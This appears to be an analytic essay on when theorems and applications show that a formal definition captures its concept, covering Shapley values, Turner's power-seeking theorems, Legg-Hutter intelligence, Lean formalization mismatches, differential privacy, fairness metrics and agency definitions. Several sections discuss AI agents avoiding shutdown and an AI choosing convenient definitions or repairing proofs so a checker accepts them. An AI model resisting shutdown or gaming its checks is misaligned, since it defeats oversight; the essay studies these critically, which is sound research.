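A proof is evidence that a definition is faithful to its target concept only if the proof connects the definition to something people already accept about that concept. A long list of theorems is often the most impressive part of a new framework, but people can prove theorems from any exact definition, including one that defines the wrong concept.

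### Four kinds of theorem

A uniqueness theorem, which proves that exactly one definition meets a list of conditions, makes the closest connection. Lloyd Shapley proved one in 1953 about dividing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose Ann would earn 10 alone, Bob would earn 20 alone, and together they earn 50. Shapley's conditions are roughly these:

- the shares add up to the total;
- people who contribute equally get equal shares;
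- someone who never adds anything gets nothing;
- if two ventures are combined, each person's shares from them add up.

The last condition lets us split the example into three ventures. One earns 10 whenever Ann takes part, another earns 20 whenever Bob does, and the third earns 20 only if both do. Ann gets all of the first, Bob gets all of the second, and each gets half of the third. So Ann must get 20 and Bob 30.

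Anyone who accepts the conditions as requirements of fairness has to accept this division, even if they had no opinion about the case. That is good evidence of faithfulness, but it is no stronger than the conditions. The fourth is less obvious than the others, and the proof relies heavily on it. Someone who thinks fairness depends on need would reject the second, and would say that Shapley's formula defines something other than fairness.

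An impossibility theorem can apply to every candidate definition at once. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions: it gives a group ranking for any set of individual rankings, the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no one person always gets their way. Any definition of what a group prefers must therefore violate at least one condition, so violating one isn't enough to reject a definition, and the theorem doesn't settle which condition to give up.

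Equivalence theorems prove that two definitions always agree. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined what can be calculated by following rules, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. This was strong evidence that the definitions were right, because they looked very different and Turing's came from an analysis of how a person calculates. By itself, though, an equivalence shows only that two definitions are both right or both wrong. An AI system could restate its own definition in new notation and prove the two equivalent, but this would be no evidence that the definition is right.

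Most theorems, such as Aumann's result that people can't agree to disagree, are just consequences of a definition. A consequence tests the definition across many situations at once. If people already had an opinion about whether the consequence is true of the concept, a match is slight evidence for the definition and a conflict is evidence against it. If nobody had an opinion, the consequence is almost no evidence either way.

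### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Some AI researchers expect highly capable agents to seek power whatever their goals are, because power is useful for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

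Turner and colleagues start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function, so a state's power depends on how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest discounted reward an agent can expect to earn starting from state s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over starting there. The factor in front keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

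Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor with three exits, each leading to a state it can never leave. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After shutdown the agent receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. From the corridor it can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so the corridor has a POWER of 3/4.

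For a very patient agent, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions, because only the end state matters and each of the four end states, counting shutdown, is equally likely to have the highest reward. That fraction equals the corridor's POWER only because the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Doubling every reward would double the POWER but leave the fraction at 3/4. A completely impatient agent would compare only the corridor with shutdown, and would avoid shutdown for half of reward functions.

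The result doesn't depend on random rewards. Say the four end states have rewards of 9, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 9 in only six of the 24 possible orders. For each of those six, swapping shutdown's reward with another end state's gives an order in which avoiding shutdown is best. Turner and colleagues generalize this symmetry argument. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then, under some conditions on how the states connect, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. This is what "tend to" means in their title.

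They also show that it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. In one small environment, going north leads to more POWER than going northeast (3/4 against 2/3), but going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### Whether POWER is power

These theorems are consequences of the definition, so they support it only where they match what people already thought about power. Some do, since nearly everyone would agree that staying alive leaves an agent with more control over the future than dying. Turner and colleagues also compare POWER with an older measure called empowerment, which in simple worlds depends only on how many states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. In one of their examples, two states have equal empowerment, but one gives the agent more control over the states it passes through on the way, and POWER correctly ranks that one higher.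 But Turner and colleagues chose the examples themselves, so this is fairly weak evidence.

Turner and colleagues also give a counterexample to their definition, POWER. Some policy leads you to buy the winning lottery ticket, so an optimal policy would have you buy it, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. POWER ignores the difference between what an agent could do and what it knows how to do. They offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about, but they prove their main theorems for the original definition.

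A bigger gap is that the original worry was about AI systems taking power away from humans, and the corridor contains no humans. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else. They only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this kind of gap premise shifting, because the theorems establish a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophe requires. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. He also cites work by Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

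Thorstad's objection about designers is just as serious. The 3/4 figure comes from counting every arrangement of rewards equally, but people choose reward functions on purpose. If a designer gives shutdown the highest reward, it doesn't matter that 18 of the 24 arrangements would have favoured something else. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but as Thorstad says, it needs a separate argument.

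The count also depends on how the modeller divides the end states. If the agent could choose among four kinds of shutdown with different rewards, avoiding shutdown would be best for only 3/7 of reward functions. Treating shutdown as one state is reasonable if the agent has no control over what happens afterwards, but that is a claim about the world that the theorem doesn't establish.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

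The theorems are about optimal policies, which Turner and colleagues considered a reasonable formalization of highly intelligent agents. They warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, but expected their main conclusions to apply to learned policies too. Alexander Turner, the first author, later became a sharp critic of that inference.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training by reward doesn't generally produce a system that pursues reward. Rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them. If an AI has never been rewarded for thinking about seizing control of its reward button, training hasn't strengthened such thoughts, so the AI has no particular reason to press the button. He compares the opposite view to thinking that your learning algorithm can force you to become a drug addict. Some learning algorithms, such as value iteration, do provably reach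 an optimal policy. But value iteration repeatedly updates an estimate for every state, and a language model has far too many possible inputs for that.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner writes that he misdirected "thousands of hours" toward power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. He still finds the theorems interesting, but as results about the goals an agent plans with, not about the reward function people trained it on. He changed his view of which systems the theorems describe without finding any error in the proofs, so a reviewer who only checked the proofs would have missed the problem.

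*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) offers a partial defence by dropping the assumption of optimality. It calls a decision-making process retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its utility function, can redirect it towards other outcomes. If each parameter setting that leads to shutdown has several counterparts that lead elsewhere, then most settings avoid shutdown, even if the agent often chooses badly. In the corridor example, an agent that looked at two of the four end states at random and picked the better one would, by symmetry, still avoid shutdown for 3/4 of reward functions.

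This answers the objection that real systems aren't optimal, but it makes the word "seek" harder to defend. An agent that ignored rewards and picked one of the four end states at random would also avoid shutdown three times out of four, and nobody would say it was seeking anything. The proof works by counting outcomes, so it doesn't show whether an agent wants to stay on or just has more ways to stay on. That difference may not matter for predicting whether a system will end up switched off, but it does matter for predicting whether the system would resist someone trying to switch it off.

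### Universal intelligence and the choice of machine

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal definition of intelligence, which they described informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so simple environments count for more. AIXI, an idealized agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score.

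The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. Consider two environments, one that pays agents for pressing a left button and one that pays them for pressing a right button. Suppose the shortest programs for them are 3 and 10 bits long on one machine, and 10 and 3 bits long on another. The first machine gives the left-button environment a weight of 1/8 and the right-button environment a weight of 1/1024. If only these two environments count, an agent that always presses left is rated 128 times as intelligent as one that always presses right on the first machine, and the ranking is reversed on the second.

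For many purposes the choice of reference machine hardly matters, because switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for very long programs. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the length is an exponent, so those extra bits can change a weight by an enormous factor. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any computable policy, even always pressing left, can score as close to the maximum as you like if you choose the right reference machine. They also proved that an AIXI built for one machine can score almost the minimum on another.

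Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. Roughly, if one policy beats another somewhere, there is an environment that rewards the losing policy at the first point where the two differ. Hutter's theorem was true, but it was no evidence that AIXI is intelligent, since a policy of always pressing left is also Pareto optimal.

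Legg and Hutter could reply that a sensible person would choose a natural reference machine. Perhaps so, but nobody has found an agreed definition of "natural" here, and that choice would then supply much of the definition of intelligence. The informal description left open how much each environment should count, and the formula leaves this to the choice of machine. POWER has a similar weakness because it averages over reward functions. Turner and colleagues deal with it better by considering all rearrangements of any set of rewards, although they still have to count the rearrangements equally.

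### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant such as Lean checks only what someone typed in, so it can't verify that the definitions and arguments match those in an accompanying paper.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper argues that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published a Lean version of the proof, which a different AI model produced in 17 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper's proof with the Lean version and finds that they don't match.

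One mismatch is in a lemma that bounds the derivatives of one function using the derivatives of another. To bound m derivatives of the first function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the second, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and doesn't confirm the lemma. In another case, the paper bounds an effect of pressure using one measure of the flow's size. The Lean version also needs a second measure and uses a different argument.

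Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's argument. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy between the paper and the code, which Hansen's team found only after two weeks of detailed checking.

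In a smaller example from the study, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot an invalid proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, but the expression equals 1 there. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts its proof has an incentive to repair a bad argument or replace a good one, because any valid proof of the claim passes, whether or not it follows the original argument.

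Mistranslated definitions are more dangerous for philosophy than mistranslated proofs. In another example, Bastounis and colleagues define a number as the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation can set n to 0 and prove theorems about it without an error message. The same could happen to someone who defined N as the smallest number of levels of knowledge that makes a fact fully public. If no finite number is enough, Lean would set N to 0, and the theorems about N would not be about publicity.

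Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every definition of this form, whether it picks anything out. This holds even for a program that could tell whether any other program eventually stops. People can still settle the question for particular definitions, as Bastounis and colleagues did here.

Translation projects have had mixed results. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems checking much of the work for faithfulness. It reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who looked through them couldn't find any that were accurate. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes much better results since then. In September, Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, and experts concluded that it worked. In November,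 independent experts were also satisfied with translations by the startup Axiom Math, including one of a large algebraic geometry textbook.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it is short and uses only whole numbers and powers. A person can confirm that the Lean version is right and let the computer check the 13 million lines. A textbook is harder because each of its definitions has to be right. A philosophical framework is more like the textbook, so Axiom's result is the more encouraging one here, although a framework often has no standard version to compare against.

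AI systems can also help find mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked a GPT-6 model about the two Navier–Stokes passages, it identified the discrepancies in just over three minutes each. But they had told it where to look and what they suspected, so this doesn't show how many discrepancies it would find unprompted. Translating the Lean code back into English has a similar limitation, because someone must check that translation too. A simpler precaution is to prove some basic facts about each definition, starting with the fact that it applies to something.

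People also need to be able to read the proofs. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. An unreadable proof would be a bigger loss for a philosophical framework than for a famous yes-or-no question. Readers of Turner and colleagues' proof can see that it rests on counting options, and can then ask whether counting options has much to do with seeking power. If they had only a certificate from Lean, they would learn just that the theorem is true.

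### Definitions chosen because theorems follow

People often choose a definition because they can prove things with it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos told the story of Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces (polyhedra), in which corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some mathematicians responded by tightening the definition of a polyhedron to exclude the hollow cube.

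Narrowing a definition to make theorems easier to prove can be useful in mathematics, where the narrower class may be the interesting one and hardly anyone minds if the word changes meaning. Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness even supports doing so. It is riskier when the definition is meant to capture a concept people already use, because the excluded cases may be the ones they were worried about. For example, it is much easier to prove theorems about optimal policies than about trained systems, but the worry was about systems that people would actually build.

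An AI system rewarded for theorems would have the same incentive, with fewer restraints. Suppose a developer asks one to prove that an honest assistant never deceives anyone, where an honest assistant asserts only what it believes. The system could define deceiving as asserting something you believe to be false. The theorem follows in one line, and Lean will accept it. But an estate agent who says that no buyer has ever complained about the damp, when the house has never had a buyer, deceives people with a true statement. A definition that covered this case would have to mention what the listener will infer, and the theorem would then be false.

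The system needn't intend any of this. Suppose that 10 of its 100 candidate definitions are faithful, and that it can prove the desired theorem from 20% of the faithful ones and 40% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the theorem is plausibly easier to prove from an unfaithful definition, which can omit whatever makes the proof hard. The system then has 2 faithful definitions and 36 unfaithful ones that yield the theorem. If it submits one of these at random, the chance that it is faithful is about 5%, compared with 10% for a random pick from all 100 candidates. Training on this reward would lower the chance further, because the system would learn to propose more definitions like those that yield the theorem, most of which are unfaithful.

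One remedy is for someone else to choose the theorems before the system proposes a definition, including some that would not follow from a convenient but wrong definition. For deception, that person could require a proof that a speaker can deceive someone by saying only true things, which would have ruled out the one-line definition.

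## Applications: does working in practice show that the concept was captured?

Someone who proposes a definition can often choose theorems that suit it, but has less control over what happens when other people use it. So success in practice seems like better evidence that the definition captures the concept. Privacy and fairness are good test cases because both have widely used formal definitions, and people still dispute whether those definitions capture them.

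### Differential privacy

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a town's residents use illegal drugs. Each resident tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss a second coin and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. Stanley Warner proposed the idea, called randomized response, in 1965.

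If p is the share of residents who use drugs, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2. So if 30% of residents say yes, about 10% use drugs. But one person's answer reveals little. A yes is three times as likely from a user as from a non-user, so it can raise a neighbour's suspicion from 10% to at most 25%.

Differential privacy turns this limit into a general definition. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced it, describe a server that adds random noise to the true answer before releasing it. A procedure M for releasing results is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and any set E of possible results,

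P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E)

In the survey, the ratio of the two probabilities is at most 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy. If the researcher repeats the question and residents toss fresh coins, the ratio can reach 9 and ε doubles to 2.2. An organisation can therefore keep a running total of how much privacy it has used up.

### The 2020 census

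US law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010 the bureau relied mainly on swapping households' records. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, explain why the bureau switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census. Cheap computing and commercial databases had made it realistic for an attacker to reconstruct individual records from published tables. The bureau also couldn't publish the details of its swapping method without weakening the protection, whereas it can publish everything about a differentially private method except the random numbers.

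*Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021) gives a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for housing data. A test version in April 2021 used a total of 12.2, which the bureau raised after data users asked for more accuracy.

On its face, a privacy guarantee at 19.61 is almost empty. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) notes that e^19.61 is over 300 million. An attacker who thought some fact about you had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become 99.7% sure of it, and the guarantee would still hold. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critical case study of the bureau's project, quotes McSherry, one of the inventors, as calling Apple's use of 14 per day "relatively pointless".

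That calculation gives an upper limit on what an attacker could learn, and the actual amount may be far lower. Abowd and colleagues did their accounting in a variant of differential privacy that no single ε summarizes, and they note that adding the values for people and housing gives only a rough total. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) acknowledges that reasoning from the definition fails when ε is large, but also reports that the bureau's own tests found protection against an attack at a large ε.

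So the noise may well have protected people, but the evidence for this comes from the tests, and the formal guarantee adds little. According to the privacy researcher Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the bureau compared several methods that stopped the reconstruction attack and chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics most useful, not because of its mathematics. That is a good reason to use a method, but it is hardly evidence that the definition behind it captures privacy.

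The bureau's later decision to stop using differential privacy is equally weak evidence about whether the definition captured the concept of privacy. States across the country drew their districts from the noisy data, as Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports. Then in June 2026 a U.S. Department of Commerce order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), banned added noise in all new Census Bureau statistics. The bureau may now only publish less detail or withhold figures. U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The ban also covers record swapping, which was never differentially private. North Carolina's budget office adds that officials found such techniques hard to explain (North Carolina OSBM,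 2026). A definition that captured privacy perfectly could have met the same objections.

### What the definition leaves out

Suppose a health survey finds that nine in ten welders at a shipyard have hearing loss. An insurer who knows that Carl is a welder there now thinks he probably has it too, and raises his premium. A differentially private survey allows this because the insurer would have learned almost the same thing if Carl had not taken part, though Carl may still feel that the survey exposed something private. Abowd and colleagues explicitly state that the definition permits statistical inferences about a person, which depend on aggregate data, and limits only those that need the person's own record.

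This choice is deliberate and seems hard to avoid. A rule that prevented anyone from learning anything new about Carl would also prevent the survey from finding out how shipyards affect people's hearing.

A different criticism is that privacy is about whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, and mostly not about inference. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues for this account, which she calls contextual integrity. A patient expects their doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to their employer. Both disclosures are exact, so neither is differentially private for any ε, and the formal definition can't distinguish them as Nissenbaum's account does.

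Dwork more or less concedes this in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*. She writes that people usually associate a loss of privacy with a failure to control who has access to information, where it goes or what it is used for, and that differential privacy deals with a problem that remains even when all of these are under control. The definition therefore seems faithful to the question of how much taking part in a dataset adds to what others can learn about you from the results, but it doesn't address whether the hospital should have shared the data in the first place.

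### Two definitions of a fair risk score

US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants, which its developer, Northpointe, disputed. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) summarizes the dispute. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated a much larger share of Black than of white defendants as high risk. But defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

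These are two formal definitions of fairness. Calibration requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Error rate balance requires that each group has the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk) and the same false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk). Both sound reasonable, but an invented example shows how they conflict:

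| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffenders | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Reoffenders among them | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Reoffenders among them | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The tool is calibrated because, in both groups, people with a high rating have a 60% chance of reoffending and people with a low rating have a 20% chance. Yet someone who won't reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high rating in group A as in group B.

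A better tool wouldn't remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the criteria can't all hold when groups reoffend at different rates. To see why, let p be a group's rate of reoffending, v the share of its high-risk people who reoffend, and m its false negative rate. Counting the people in each category gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

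For group A this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 60%. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless v is 1 and the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals p. Call the average score of its reoffenders a and the average score of everyone else b, so that

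p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Balance requires a and b to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which means the tool predicts everyone's behaviour with certainty.

Neither definition is enough for fairness on its own. A tool that considered only people's group, and scored everyone in A at 50% and everyone in B at 30%, would be perfectly calibrated, but hardly anyone would call it fair. A court could equalize the false positive rates in the table by rating another 32 harmless people in group B as high risk, which would help nobody in group A. Each definition is still useful. A judge needs calibration to know what a score means, while a defendant who won't reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly rated high risk.

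### The charge of abstraction

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object to the whole approach because they think it is a mistake to treat fairness as a property that software can have apart from its social setting. They describe several errors, including the framing trap (modelling only part of the system in which fairness matters) and the formalism trap (supposing that a mathematical definition can settle what fairness means). They recommend that designers pay more attention to process and include the people around the software in their analysis.

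In one example of the framing trap, a tool has equal error rates, but judges detain everyone it rates high risk in one group and release half of those it rates high risk in the other. The tool still meets the definition, even though the court treats the groups very differently. The numbers in the table are also meant to count people who reoffended, but in practice the data usually record arrests, which depend on where the police patrol.

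A defender of formal definitions can reply that ProPublica and Northpointe were each insisting on something that seemed obviously necessary, and that informal argument hadn't revealed that the two demands couldn't both be met. A human judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk faces the same arithmetic, and a better process won't change it. This reply seems right but incomplete. The definitions helped people find out which demands are compatible, even though neither is a full account of fairness. But, as with Arrow's theorem, people still have to choose which demand to give up, and Selbst and colleagues are right that meeting one of the definitions doesn't make a court fair.

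### From usefulness to faithfulness

Solving a practical problem is evidence that a definition captures the intended concept only if a definition of something else would probably have failed at the same problem.

The Census Bureau needed to publish useful tables while preventing people from reconstructing records. Differential privacy solves that problem by defining what it means for one record to have limited influence on the results. The bureau could have used the definition in the same way if its inventors had called it stability. In 2015 a group that included Dwork applied it to stop analysts from drawing false conclusions when they test many ideas on the same data, a problem that has nothing to do with privacy. Similarly, a judge could use a calibrated score to estimate risk without thinking of calibration as fairness.

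Suppose a reviewer thinks a faithful definition has a 90% chance of succeeding in an application, and a useful definition of a related concept has an 80% chance. Success then favors the faithful definition by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. A second success on the same sort of problem adds little, because whatever let the wrong definition succeed the first time will probably let it succeed again.

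Some problems are stricter tests of a definition. In the two generals problem, for example, a definition of common knowledge that stopped at a finite number of levels would have failed.

### A useful trial for a machine's definition

Suppose an AI system proposes a definition of deception, a property website uses it to filter out deceptive adverts, and complaints fall by a third. The fall alone doesn't show that the definition captured deception, because a filter that only looked for false statements might have reduced complaints as much, and so might one that removed adverts for bad houses.

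The website could test this by randomly assigning adverts to the proposed filter or to one of these simpler substitutes. The test should include two kinds of advert on which the filter and the substitutes disagree. A faithful filter should reject the estate agent's true but misleading remark about the damp, and accept an honest advert for a damp house even though buyers may be disappointed. If the proposed filter gets both kinds right more often than the substitutes do, neither substitute can explain its success.

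Buyers who don't know the definition should judge whether an advert misled them. If the website used the definition to decide which adverts were deceptive, the filter would succeed automatically. The census has a similar problem. A small ε shows only that a method meets the definition of privacy, whereas trying to identify people in the published data can show that the method fails to protect them.

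AI systems could run such trials quickly and on a large scale, which would be an advantage. Differential privacy took 14 years to go from its founding paper to a national census. Between October 2019 and April 2021, the U.S. Census Bureau released five test versions, and outsiders found problems such as less accurate counts for tribal areas. AI systems might write a definition, build it into software and install the software everywhere within a week.

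Some of the evidence would still arrive slowly. For example, it takes two years to find out whether defendants reoffend within two years. Abowd and colleagues note that withholding figures can protect people until someone publishes a missing piece of information, perhaps long afterwards. If definitions were deployed faster, many more people would depend on a definition before its first informative failure, and it would be harder to replace.

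Counting users would also become less informative, because a thousand copies of one AI system may adopt a definition through what is really a single decision. And if people see the system's labels every day, they may start to use the word "deceptive" as the labels do, and a definition that was wrong at first would then match ordinary usage. Developers who want to know whether the definition matched the original concept should collect people's judgments about test cases before they release it.

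## Reception in alignment research: formal definitions of agency

Since 2018, AI researchers have proposed formal definitions of agency, which is roughly the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. These definitions have seen less use and public dispute than differential privacy and calibration. People wrote all of them, so their reception gives some idea of how the field treats a new formalization when AI authorship is not in question.

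Safety arguments, such as the theorems about power-seeking, often assume that the modeller has already identified the agent. In an AI system with several trained parts, it can be unclear which parts are agents and what their goals are, and a wrong guess can make the system look safer than it is.

Much of the work uses structural causal games. These are causal models like Halpern and Pearl's in which some variables are decisions, some are utilities (what the agents try to maximize) and the rest are chance variables. Equations fix how the chance and utility variables depend on their causes, while the agents choose how to make their decisions.

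*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The mouse's choice is a decision variable, its position is a chance variable, and whether it gets the cheese is a utility variable.

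### Would the system adapt?

In this example the modeller declares that the mouse is an agent, but Kenton and colleagues want experiments to settle whether it is. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

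To test for this, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its decision rule, and the mechanisms of the ice and the cheese are the probabilities 0.75 and 0.9. When an experimenter changes a mechanism, the change stays in place for many rounds so that the mouse can adapt. The procedure has three steps.

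1. Change one variable or mechanism at a time, hold all the others fixed, and draw an arrow to whatever responds.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, check whether V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything further on, and whether it stops responding when V no longer affects anything further on.
3. If the answer to both is yes, label V a decision and W a utility that it serves.

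The mouse's rule depends on where the cheese usually is. Getting the cheese affects nothing further on, so the first check changes nothing. The second check also succeeds, because the mouse would have no reason to adapt if its choice no longer affected where it went. The rule also depends on how slippery the ice is, but only while the mouse's position affects its chance of getting the cheese. The procedure therefore correctly treats the position as a means and the cheese as the goal.

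Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent responds optimally to every change. But the proof starts from a game whose decisions and utilities are already known, and shows that experiments can recover them. It supports the procedure more than the definition, because someone who thinks agency requires beliefs or consciousness could still accept the proof.

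They also report two ways the procedure fails when an assumption doesn't hold. If a human and a robot share one utility, it merges them into a single agent. It also misses an agent whose choice can affect its own utility only by changing another agent's policy.

### Does a goal predict what the system does?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a different test, the intentional stance, under which we are justified in treating something as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict its behaviour. Two of the formal definitions turn this test into a calculation.

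Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. The description of a device states what it does in response to each input. The description of an agent states a goal, and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. An observer starts by thinking the two equally likely, then watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

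P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right averages over many possible goals or devices. In one version, a description that takes n bits gets a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter descriptions count for much more. Suppose one goal and one device rule both predict the behaviour perfectly, and no other description matters. If the goal takes 10 fewer bits to state, the odds that the system is an agent are 2^10 to one, or about a thousand to one.

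A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is on what Orseau and colleagues call the knife edge, since "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. Their third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

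Orseau and colleagues acknowledge a technical problem with this version. A description of a device may include a general planning program, so "run the planner with this goal" is itself a device. It takes only a fixed number of extra bits, so the odds in favour of an agent can never rise above a fixed limit. They consider also penalizing descriptions that take a long time to compute, but then nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest reducing the weight of each goal from 2^(−n) to 2^(−2n). This looks like adjusting the test until it gives the expected answers. Legg's earlier definition of intelligence had a similar weakness, since the choice of reference machine could reverse its rankings.

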